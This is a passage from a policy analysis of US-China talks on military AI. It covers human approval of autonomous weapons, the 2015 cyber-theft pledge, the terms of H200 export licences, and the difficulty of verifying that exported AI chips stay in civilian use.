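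Some defensive weapons have to fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. A missile skimming the waves at roughly the speed of sound covers its last two kilometres in about six seconds, and some US and Chinese warships carry guns that can fire at such missiles automatically. Neither navy will give up those guns, so a workable promise has to exempt them. It is easy to write an exemption for a gun that protects one ship, but much harder to write one for a national missile shield such as Trump's planned Golden Dome. Interceptors meant to hit missiles soon after launch would have a few minutes at most, and if they destroyed a rocket that turned out to be carrying a satellite, the other country would certainly call that a major action.

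AI that only recommends targets raises the opposite problem, because a human makes the decision, at least formally. If a system gives a targeting officer 200 proposed targets and two hours to review them, the officer has 36 seconds for each. That is enough time to read a label and glance at a picture, but not to check whether the lorry in the picture is military or civilian. This review would satisfy every version of Bessent's wording, even though the officer would add very little judgment.

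### What the two militaries have already published

The Defense Department sets US policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023 under Biden. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each shot. Developers of most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but the directive waives that review for some systems, including supervised ones that defend a crewed ship or base against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

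China set out its position in a 2018 working paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Its diplomats favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which sounds stricter than the American policy, but the paper defines these weapons so narrowly that hardly any military would want one. They must be lethal, work without human intervention throughout a task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that hunts on its own but can be switched off falls outside the definition. The ban China supported would also cover only use, leaving countries free to develop the weapons.

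Bessent's narrowest wording is compatible with both positions, and neither military would have to change much to honour it. His broadest wording would conflict with the American directive, which allows a weapon to select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated it. The Pentagon would have to rewrite its rules first, and Bessent mentioned no plan to do so. Any understanding therefore probably restates existing practice, as the nuclear statement did.

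### Why inspectors could hardly check it

Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large and have to be stored somewhere, but the requirement for human approval in an AI weapon is usually a few lines of software. A drone might be programmed to find a vehicle, send a picture to an operator and wait for approval before it fires. An engineer could remove the instruction to wait, or set the waiting time to zero, and the drone would look the same from the outside. The engineer could also change a thousand drones overnight with a software update.

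An inspector could confirm only how a drone worked on the day of the visit, and even that would require access to its code. No military would willingly grant this access, since a rival who knows how a drone recognises targets can work out how to fool it. Records of each human approval would help a little, but the weapon's owner would keep them and could fake them.

The autonomous mode also has a legitimate military purpose. In a war, the enemy will try to jam the radio link between drone and operator, and a drone that cannot act without the link becomes useless. Both militaries therefore have good reason to build weapons that can work without an operator, while promising that an operator will normally control them. Even if inspectors found the autonomous mode, they might learn nothing about when commanders intend to use it.

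Outsiders may find some evidence after a battle of whether people controlled the weapons. If drones strike hundreds of moving targets within seconds of each other while every radio link is down, people probably did not approve each strike. Leaks, defectors and captured weapons could reveal more. But this evidence would come only after the start of the fighting that the promise was meant to prevent. Researchers are working on technical ways to verify other parts of AI, but checking whether a person approved a weapon's strikes is among the least promising uses for them.

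### What an unchecked promise can still do

A promise of this kind mainly affects the government that makes it. Officials write the requirements for a weapon years before anyone uses it, and at some point a contractor will offer to save a few seconds by removing the human approval step. A public commitment by the president gives officials who want to keep that step an argument that is hard to overrule. Later, an officer ordered to switch off the approval step can ask whether the order is consistent with the president's promise. The officer may lose the argument, but someone senior will then have to take responsibility for the order.

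This could also work in China, perhaps better than outsiders would expect, because Xi chairs the commission that commands the armed forces and officers study his speeches closely. But Xi would have to say specifically that humans must stay in control of weapons. A Chinese officer who wanted to object could currently cite only the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and, for everything else, one general sentence about AI. The missing Chinese text therefore matters more than it would in ordinary diplomacy, where each side often describes a meeting in its own way.

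The promise also makes a breach more damaging if someone exposes it. If evidence emerges that its drones choose their own targets, a government that has promised human control has to deny or explain the evidence to allies who may have relied on its word, while a government that has promised nothing can dismiss it. Vague wording makes this effect much weaker, because the accused government can always reply that the operation was not major or that a human was involved.

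Promises to keep humans in control of weapons would probably hold up better in a tense peace than in a long war, when jamming and losses would push both militaries to remove human operators. A promise that lasted only through the peace would still be worth having, because a machine's mistake during that time could start a war that neither government wanted.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

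The two countries have made a promise without verification before, and in that case outsiders could measure the results. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" (SC Media, *China cyber incursions drop, but more focused, report*). The pledge covered theft for commercial gain but not ordinary spying. Two weeks later, a witness from the US security company FireEye told Congress that the best likely result was less pressure from Chinese hackers (FireEye, *Statement for the Record*, 2015).

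In June 2016 FireEye published a study of 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or working for Chinese state interests. It counted more than 60 intrusions in February 2013 and only a handful in April 2016, according to China Digital Times' *Chinese Hacking Activity Despite Continued Threats* (2016). *Chinese cyberespionage is down. That's a win for Obama's diplomacy*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, puts the fall at more than 90 percent, from 60 to 70 intrusions a month to about five. FireEye sells protection against hackers and had no commercial reason to report fewer intrusions, which makes the finding more believable.

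The timing makes it harder to credit the pledge for the decline in Chinese economic cyber espionage. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, and was steepest in July 2015. The criminal charges that ended the cyber working group came in May 2014, just before the decline, and in 2015 the US was preparing sanctions. In NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*, FireEye's Kevin Mandia named the threat of sanctions as one of several causes. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reforms of the Chinese military, which may have stopped officers from hacking companies for private profit.

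Others doubted how much hacking had fallen. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* warned that Chinese hackers might have become harder to detect, and John Carlin, a US assistant attorney general, agreed that the remaining attacks were more focused. Some hackers had also changed targets. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, recorded a nearly threefold rise in Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries in the first seven months of 2016. One critic told The Christian Science Monitor that FireEye's sample was too small to show a trend.

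The best evidence that the pledge itself had an effect comes from genetic research, a field in which China wanted foreign technology. FireEye saw Chinese groups target Western companies in this field before September 2015 and do so far less afterwards, according to an article in Lawfare by a FireEye employee. In this case the fall does coincide with the pledge, but the data cover one industry and come from one company. Theft did not stop completely. At least two US companies suffered intrusions in 2016, and a senior US official would not say that China was fully complying, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage* (2016). China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed commercial cyber-espionage "in all forms" (Carrier Management, 2016).

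The improvement did not last. In November 2018, during the first Trump administration's trade war, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency publicly accused China of breaking the pledge. A month later the Justice Department charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a hacking campaign against technology companies. China denied the accusations, and neither man was in American custody. In Lima, on the same day as the nuclear statement, Biden complained to Xi about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure, which the 2015 pledge did not cover.

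Pressure was probably the main reason theft fell after the 2015 pledge, but the pledge gave Beijing a dignified way to respond and may have helped keep theft down for two or three years. That is a decent result for a promise without inspectors, but a promise about weapons would not be backed by a comparable threat of sanctions. Violations would also be harder for outsiders to detect, because the evidence that a drone fired without approval is held by the military that owns it, whereas in 2015 a private company could find and count breaches on the victims' own computers.

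Negotiators could reduce the second problem somewhat by getting officers to discuss the promise regularly. The two militaries' working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Xinhua. In separate talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, the militaries reviewed how well both had followed their code of conduct for encounters at sea and in the air, according to China's Ministry of National Defense. Nobody inspects ships or aircraft under that code, but each side can see what the other's pilots do. Officers reviewing a promise on AI would mostly have to take each other's word, but they could at least agree that a ship's defensive gun is exempt and a strike on an air base is not.

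## Allowing more chip exports in return for civilian-use pledges

The United States would have no ready penalty if China broke a promise about autonomous weapons, but it could at least stop selling American chips to Chinese companies that broke a promise to use them only for civilian work. Washington already licenses some sales on roughly these terms, so a wider exemption would build on existing rules.

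### The rules for selling H200s

Until 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send powerful AI chips to China under a "presumption of denial", which meant it refused nearly all of them. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS now considers each application on its merits if the chip is no more powerful than roughly an H200 and the exporter meets a list of conditions.

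The chip must have a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. By Nvidia's published specifications, the H200 scores about 15,800. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's competitor AMD, scores just under 21,000, so BIS seems to have set the limit with that chip in mind. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can fetch data, and it matters most when a company runs a finished model for its users. The main data-centre chips in Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceed both limits.

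To protect American customers, sales to China must not delay any US order or take factory capacity away from chips meant for US users. The combined performance of all the chips of one model sent to China and Macau is also capped at half of what American customers have received since that model went on sale. If American customers had received two million H200s, for example, China and Macau could receive one million. The cap never shrinks, because the count is cumulative, and it does not depend on how Chinese buyers behave.

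Before any shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must test a sample of the chips. The lab must be headquartered in the US, do the testing there and have no stake in the deal. BIS can disqualify it at any time. The lab certifies that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated, but does not verify how the buyer uses them.

For that, BIS relies on paperwork about the customer. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own clients, and list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and a few other places. A buyer that rents out computing power also may not give the weights of models trained on the chips to users not listed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would stop it from publishing a model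 trained on its licensed H200s, but Alibaba is unlikely to read it that way.

Finally, the exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. This is the existing civilian-use pledge. An American seller makes it about a Chinese customer, and the Chinese government makes no pledge of its own.

Trump announced in December 2025 that the US government would take 25 percent of these sales, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. The rule does not mention this payment, which the government collects as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips must go through an American laboratory on their way to China, so the tariff applies when they enter the United States. This route probably also avoids a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

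### Who received licences

On 19 November Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called this the most detailed disclosure ever made under the export control law. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million chips to companies with Chinese ties. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, across 21 applications up to 11 May, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000.

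The Defense Department lists all four of those companies as having ties to the Chinese military. Some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Being listed also does not make a company a "military end user" under export law, which is a separate legal category, so BIS did not necessarily break its own rule. But BIS accepted these buyers as civilian even though the Defense Department describes them as military companies, so the label "civilian" does little to settle whether a buyer has military ties.

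### The November rule on rented chips

A Chinese company that cannot import enough chips can rent time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore, which was largely legal until November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will supply a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo.

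"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, counted across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, which is plenty for a medium-sized business or a university department but far too few to train a frontier model. The duty also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips.

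The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers diversion unusually likely. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. BIS had released it on 16 November, and the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that day that it took effect immediately. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that companies had 90 days to obtain licences. Under the rule's text, that period applies only to data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers, which puts their deadline in mid-February 2027.

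The rule became law on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security stated in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent was therefore tightening chip controls and talking to China about AI safety in the same week.

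On 31 May, about two weeks after the Beijing summit, BIS confirmed in guidance that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The January policy did not help those subsidiaries because BIS still presumes it will refuse their applications, so on paper a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Kuala Lumpur.

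There is some evidence that diplomacy slowed the tightening of chip export controls. Bessent complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and that investigators suspect of diverting chips. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Washington has already made a small concession on chips for the sake of the relationship, quietly and without getting a pledge in return.

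### How a wider exemption could work

Negotiators would first have to choose which chips to allow. They could offer more H200s, by raising the cap or dropping the tariff, or offer a more powerful chip. A B200-type Blackwell chip does a bit more than twice as much work as an H200. Nvidia has also designed a reduced Blackwell chip for China, the B30A, but Washington had not agreed to release it as of May, according to Domino Theory. A cautious offer would allow chips that run models well but are hard to link into large training clusters. That distinction is less reassuring than it was a few years ago because companies now use so much compute to run models.

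The choice of buyers matters at least as much. A hospital group or a carmaker uses its chips for fairly few purposes, which an auditor could learn. A cloud company is harder to audit because it has thousands of customers, whose work changes every hour. Limiting the exemption to buyers like hospitals and carmakers would make the pledges easier to check, but cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent want most of the chips, so a deal without them might not interest Beijing.

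BIS has already written one exemption based on how chips are used. The November rule does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops use to suggest products and social media companies use to pick the next video, because BIS considers them less of a threat. A Chinese video company may therefore rent thousands of American chips abroad to rank clips, but the data centre's owner needs a licence if the company wants to train a chatbot on them. The owner has to know which job is running, but has a commercial reason not to check closely.

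The pledge could come from Chinese companies or from the Chinese government. A company can promise not to let the military use its computers, and the United States can cut off its chip supply if it breaks that promise. But a 2017 Chinese law obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and no Chinese company could refuse the army and then say so in public. A pledge by the Chinese government would cover such demands from the state. It would also turn every breach into a diplomatic dispute, so American officials who value the relationship might prefer not to find breaches. Asking for both pledges is probably sensible, with the company answerable for its records and the government answerable for not demanding access.

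American sellers deliver the chips at once, but the pledge has to last for years. A quota shipped in stages could partly solve this problem, but only if a check before each shipment can detect violations. Suppose the US agrees to sell 200,000 chips. If they all ship in the first month and an auditor later finds a tenth of them missing, Washington can do nothing about the other 180,000. If they ship in eight lots of 25,000 and a check finds a problem after the second lot, 50,000 chips are already in China, but the US can still withhold the other 150,000.

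The agreement would also need to state what stops the deliveries. Events that both sides can observe would work best, such as a refused visit, a count that finds chips missing, or a buyer's name on a contract with the Chinese armed forces. "Evidence of military use" would work less well, because the two governments would argue about the evidence and the US could not reveal most of it. China would want protection in return, because since 2022 Washington has restricted chips, eased the restrictions for the H200 and then cut off access to rented chips. A fixed notice period and a duty to state the reason for a suspension would be a small concession for the US.

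### Separate licences or a general exception

Negotiators could also replace individual licences with a general exception. The exporter would then decide for itself whether a sale qualifies, and BIS might learn of the sale only from a later report.

For many years the US had an exception of this kind, Licence Exception CIV, which let companies send certain goods controlled for national security reasons to civil end-users for civil purposes in China, Russia and some other countries without a licence. The exporter had to establish that the customer and the use were civilian. BIS abolished the exception from 29 June 2020, during Trump's first term. It reasoned that China and some of the other countries were deliberately combining civilian and military technology, so exporters could no longer tell with confidence who would benefit. The exporter's task has not become easier since then, and AI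 chips are a more difficult case than most of the electronics the exception covered.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained licence exceptions for companies and countries willing to accept security measures, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Those exceptions were not aimed at China. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. A negotiator could still borrow the principle that a buyer earns easier access by accepting scrutiny.

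A general exception for China, though, would save little work. BIS expected the January policy to bring about 100 more applications a year. The approved chips were covered by only 21 applications, few enough for officials to review individually, with an average of about 42,000 chips each. Nvidia's main complaint is the delay, since review and licensing took more than half a year, according to PBS News. A deadline for decisions would fix that and still let BIS refuse a doubtful buyer. The case for a general exception is mostly political, because it would show Beijing that access does not depend on an official approving each sale. But without those approvals, Washington would lose its best opportunity to stop a bad sale in advance.

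### How much compute the chips would add

An H200 can do about a thousand trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Real training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, 10,000 H200s running for 90 days would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, somewhat more than outside researchers estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. The 75,000 chips licensed to Alibaba would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ in the same time.

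The share of China's compute this represents is less certain, because outsiders cannot count the smuggled chips and estimates of how many good chips Chinese factories produce vary widely. The table therefore shows how much each of three delivery sizes would add if China's existing AI chips were together equal to one, two or four million H200s.

| H200s delivered | China starts with the equal of 1 million | 2 million | 4 million |
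|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% more | 5% more | 2.5% more |
| 600,000 | 60% more | 30% more | 15% more |
| 879,868 (all approved chips) | 88% more | 44% more | 22% more |

The last row counts every approved chip as an H200. Some were AMD chips, which are about a third more powerful by the BIS measure, so the true addition would be somewhat larger.

Delivering everything that BIS approved would raise China's compute by more than a fifth, even on the cautious assumption in the right-hand column. That is a large concession in exchange for a promise. A deal for 100,000 chips would be much easier to defend, and if the chips were spread over many buyers, they would hardly change the race to build the strongest models. The percentages would also fall as China installs more of its own chips, so an American offer loses value the longer the talks take.

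### Whether chips are worth trading

Supporters of sales make two arguments that are in tension. The first is that sales keep China dependent on American technology. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a BIS statement in January that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Engineers who write their software for Nvidia chips find it hard to switch, and each Chinese company that stays with Nvidia is one fewer customer for Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips.

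The second argument is that Washington can use chip exports to bargain. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Domino Theory, calls the export controls "an act of aggression" and would consider loosening them in return for an AI safety pact. He points out that the controls did not stop China from building powerful AI.

The first argument supports selling the chips with or without a pledge, while the second supports withholding them until China offers something. In January the Trump administration followed the first, allowing H200 sales for a fee paid to the US Treasury. China made no commitment on AI in return. It will not now make one in exchange for permission its companies already have, so the US would have to offer something else to get a pledge.

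Mallaby's observation also somewhat weakens his own argument, because if the controls have done little to hold China back, lifting them is worth little to Beijing. Lifting them is a valuable concession only if they are holding China back, and in that case the United States would give up a real advantage.

Opponents believe more chip exports would do harm. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, thinks Beijing sees the talks as a chance to win concessions that would let it close the gap. He would pair narrow safety talks with tighter controls. Anthropic argued in a policy memo in May that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less, and both governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain from their having fewer chips, just as Nvidia gains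 from selling them, though neither interest makes the argument wrong. Bessent made a similar point in May, when he told CNBC that he did not think China would be having the same discussions if it were far ahead.

The most serious objection to a civilian-use pledge is that it could fail even if every buyer kept it. A Chinese internet company might run its shopping and video services on 50,000 Huawei chips. If it bought 50,000 H200s under a strict civilian pledge and moved those services onto them, it could rent the Huawei chips to a military laboratory without breaking any promise to the United States, and inspectors who checked the H200s every day would find no violation.

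A civilian-use pledge seems to matter less for weapons than both its supporters and critics tend to assume. The Chinese military would likely have first claim on domestic chips anyway, and it probably needs only a small fraction of the chips that internet companies use. More chips would have a larger effect on the commercial race between frontier models, which the pledge would not restrict because training a frontier chatbot is civilian work. But a model trained to write software for banks will also be good at finding flaws in a power station's software, and no pledge can allow the first ability while excluding the second.

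Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group objects to publicly attributing Chinese progress to loopholes and theft, which he thinks will make technical safety talks harder. So far, the dialogue has survived actions more serious than public criticism. Xi met Trump on the day the remote-access rule took effect, and the Chinese side did not walk out. This is weak evidence that technical talks would hold up, though, because leaders may keep a meeting while their engineers stop sharing anything useful.

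### China's reluctance to buy

In mid-May, shortly before the Beijing summit, Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but none had arrived by the end of the summit, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had talked about the chips, but MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported that chip controls were notably absent from the summit, partly because Beijing felt less urgency to get them eased. Both accounts may be true if the presidents mentioned the H200 only briefly.

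Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Kress gave no reason and had no plans for more shipments. The sales were about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter, so the company does not depend on them.

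Bessent's explanation for the few orders, that China wants to build its own chips, is only partly right, because the Chinese government has held back imports that Chinese companies seem to want. The companies need computing power, and Nvidia and AMD probably would not have sought permission to sell 3.4 million chips without some sign of interest from customers. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

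The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Revenue of $2.4 billion would mean a price of $4,000 a chip, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales at another time, or the Hong Kong figure is too high. The reports of 10,000 chips per company fit the revenue much better. At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, enough for eight companies to get 10,000 each.

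Beijing is turning away chips that Chinese companies want and Washington has approved. It appears willing to accept a few years of scarce compute to build up a domestic industry, because every H200 in a Chinese data centre is a sale that Huawei loses. Washington cannot add inspections to the terms of sale when Beijing is already refusing the chips.

Blackwell chips might be different, because Chinese factories are further from matching them and Chinese developers could fall back from the frontier without them. If the US offers chips at all, Beijing may also prefer to offer more exports of rare earths, the metals in many motors and magnets, in return, since that would be simpler for China than admitting American auditors. Chinese rare earth exports were still about half their earlier level in May, and both governments discuss them alongside chips.

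### What Congress may forbid

Congress is about to block the offer most likely to interest China, which is more chip exports. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval they needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching a measure to that bill is the surest way to get the measure passed.

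The most important of the three is the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. H200s would still need case-by-case licences. The Chip Security Act is meant to help the Commerce Department track exported chips. The Match Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to copy American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. By 8 December all three were in the House's defence bill, and Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The House had already voted 369 to 22 for a separate bill to extend export controls to rented chips, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

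The opposition is mostly commercial. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued for leaving chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. Bessent considers current restrictions sufficient, at least for older Nvidia chips.

If the ban becomes law in December, Trump could not offer Xi Blackwell chips before the middle of 2028, whatever China promised. He could not use the restriction as leverage because he could not lift it, though some would say the ban strengthens the American position by preventing him from trading the chips for too little. He could still offer more H200s, a lower tariff or more room for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Of these, only the last seems to be something that those companies badly want and Beijing has not tried to refuse.

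## Checking that exported chips stay in civilian use

If the United States sold China more H200s and every buyer signed a civilian-use pledge, American officials would still want to know whether each chip is where the exporter sent it, who is using it and what it is computing. BIS has decades of experience locating exported computers, but much less identifying their users and almost none determining what the computers are being used for.

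End-use checks, the main tool of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can take place before a sale or after delivery. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* explains that before approving a licence, BIS can send someone to check whether the buyer is a genuine business with a plausible need for the goods.

### Finding the chip

AI chips are fairly easy to count. They have serial numbers, they usually sit eight to a server, and an auditor needs to see only a sample. If Alibaba installed all 75,000 of its licensed H200s, they would fill about 9,400 servers. If a tenth of those servers had disappeared, an auditor who asked to see 29 picked at random from the seller's list would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. To have the same chance of detecting a 1 percent loss, the auditor would need to check about 300 servers, which would still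 take only a few days.

The owner could cheat by borrowing servers from another site for the day, or by putting the right labels on the wrong machines. The auditor can make borrowing harder by visiting several sites on the same day. The auditor can detect false labels by verifying each chip's identity electronically, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.

The same key also makes it possible to check a chip's location remotely. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the computer times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is no more than about 100 kilometres away. A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor could answer a computer in Singapore that quickly. If someone had moved it to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres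 away, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing the key.

This method suits chips that should be in Malaysia but may be in China. It is much less useful for chips that China has bought legally, which might be moved from a company to a military laboratory, perhaps in the same city. A move of 30 kilometres adds about 0.3 milliseconds to the round trip, which ordinary network delays could hide. The trusted computer would also have to be near the chip, so Beijing would have to allow it into the country.

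Beijing dislikes the idea of tracking exported chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in an earlier chip, the H20, and cited American proposals for tracking chips. Owners can also disconnect their chips from the internet, and some have good security reasons to do so. An agreement would therefore have to treat a chip that stops responding as missing until someone checks in person.

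### Identifying the user

A chip can stay in the approved building while someone elsewhere in the country uses it remotely. An auditor would rely mainly on the owner's customer records to find out who that is. Suppose a military laboratory asks a university department to run some calculations, and the department rents chips through a reseller. The cloud company's records would correctly show a sale to the reseller, and the reseller's would correctly show a sale to a university, but neither would show that the calculations were for the military.

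An auditor can detect hidden use more reliably by comparing records that the owner keeps for different purposes. If the electricity bill and the chips' own counters show that a data centre was busy 90 percent of the time, but the invoices account for only half of that work, somebody is using the chips for work that was not invoiced. Payments, network addresses and company ownership registers can also expose a false customer. These comparisons work well against a careless cheat, but poorly against a state that can create a company with real staff and a real bank account.

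In the 1990s, guidelines already required American officers to find out whether anyone had remote access to a computer and for what purpose, according to *Export Controls* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The officers also had to note whether the security seemed "overly strict for a commercial facility". Both checks are still sensible. But a supercomputer of that period might have had a few dozen remote users, while a large cloud company has many thousands, too many for an officer to check during a visit.

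The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has promised to "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the exporter's paperwork for H200s, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. Its January rule does not require a promise to let American inspectors into the data centre, though BIS could add that as a condition of an individual licence.

### Working out what the chip is computing

Inspectors have long known that the hardest thing to establish is what a chip is computing. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), GAO testimony to a Senate committee, reported that the visits officers made at the time did not verify what a computer was used for. Officials at the Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that a computer's use was easy to conceal. Experts could examine the data inside the machine, but this would be costly and intrusive.

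Data centre logs help somewhat, because they can show how many chips worked together, for how long and how hard. Ten thousand chips working on one job for three months are almost certainly training a large model, while millions of short jobs suggest that customers are using a finished one. But civilian companies routinely do both. To learn whether an army officer sent some of the short requests, an auditor would have to read them, along with every other customer's private messages. Neither an American nor a Chinese cloud company would agree to that. The data centre's owner also keeps the logs and could edit them.

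Even an inspector who could read everything run on the chips might not be able to tell whether the use was civilian, since the same model can serve civilians and soldiers. A finished model can also be copied and used elsewhere while the chips stay in place. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military described an intelligence tool they had built on Llama, a model the American company Meta had published for anyone to download. An inspector watching Meta's chips throughout the training would have seen nothing wrong.

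The January rule bars buyers from giving military users remote access to anything trained on the licensed chips. But once a company publishes a model, the military can download it and run it on Huawei chips, and the company would have no record of it.

China's policy of what Beijing calls military-civil fusion makes the problem worse by encouraging companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology, researchers and facilities. The aim is to have the world's most technologically advanced military by 2049, according to a Commerce Department audit that the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarises in *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. A buyer can therefore be a real civilian business and still have a military customer, though the policy does not make every Chinese company a military supplier. American AI companies also sell to the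 Pentagon.

US officials faced this difficulty in 1998 and early 1999, when the arms control agency objected to 39 proposed computer exports to China. According to GAO, 29 of the intended users were in telecommunications, and the arms control agency believed they had close ties with the military. The same telephone network can carry both civilian calls and military orders, so an inspector visiting the exchange would have learned little about the danger.

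### The odds of catching a cheat

BIS cannot visit every site, so it has to rely on samples. Suppose China has 100 sites with American chips, that 5 of them are breaking the pledge, and that inspectors visit 20 chosen at random. The chance that all 20 visits miss the 5 bad sites is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32,

which leaves a 68 percent chance of visiting at least one of them. Raising that to 95 percent would take 45 visits. If only one site were cheating, 20 visits would find it just 20 percent of the time.

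This assumes that inspectors recognise misuse whenever they visit a bad site, which is reasonable for missing chips but not for disguised users or hidden work. If each visit to a bad site has only a 50 percent chance of exposing the misuse, the chance of catching anyone falls from 68 percent to about 41 percent.

Even that is too optimistic for checks on what chips are computing. If a visit exposes misuse one time in ten, 20 visits have about a 10 percent chance of catching anyone. Visiting all 100 sites would raise the chance only to 41 percent. Inspectors who expose misuse half the time would reach the same figure with 20 visits.

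Repeating inspections can improve the chance of catching a cheat. If inspectors visit a new random selection of 20 sites each year and have a 50 percent chance of detecting misuse at each bad site they visit, the chance of catching a cheat reaches about 80 percent after three years. But a site disguised well enough to fool one team will probably fool the next, so the real figure would be lower.

These calculations also assume that inspectors choose the sites. If the Chinese government could delay visits to the 5 sites breaking the rules until their owners had removed the evidence, the chance of detection would be close to zero, however many of the other 95 sites the inspectors saw. Short notice matters for the same reason, since owners would need weeks to move thousands of servers but only minutes to stop a job and delete its files.

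### The computer that went to Changsha

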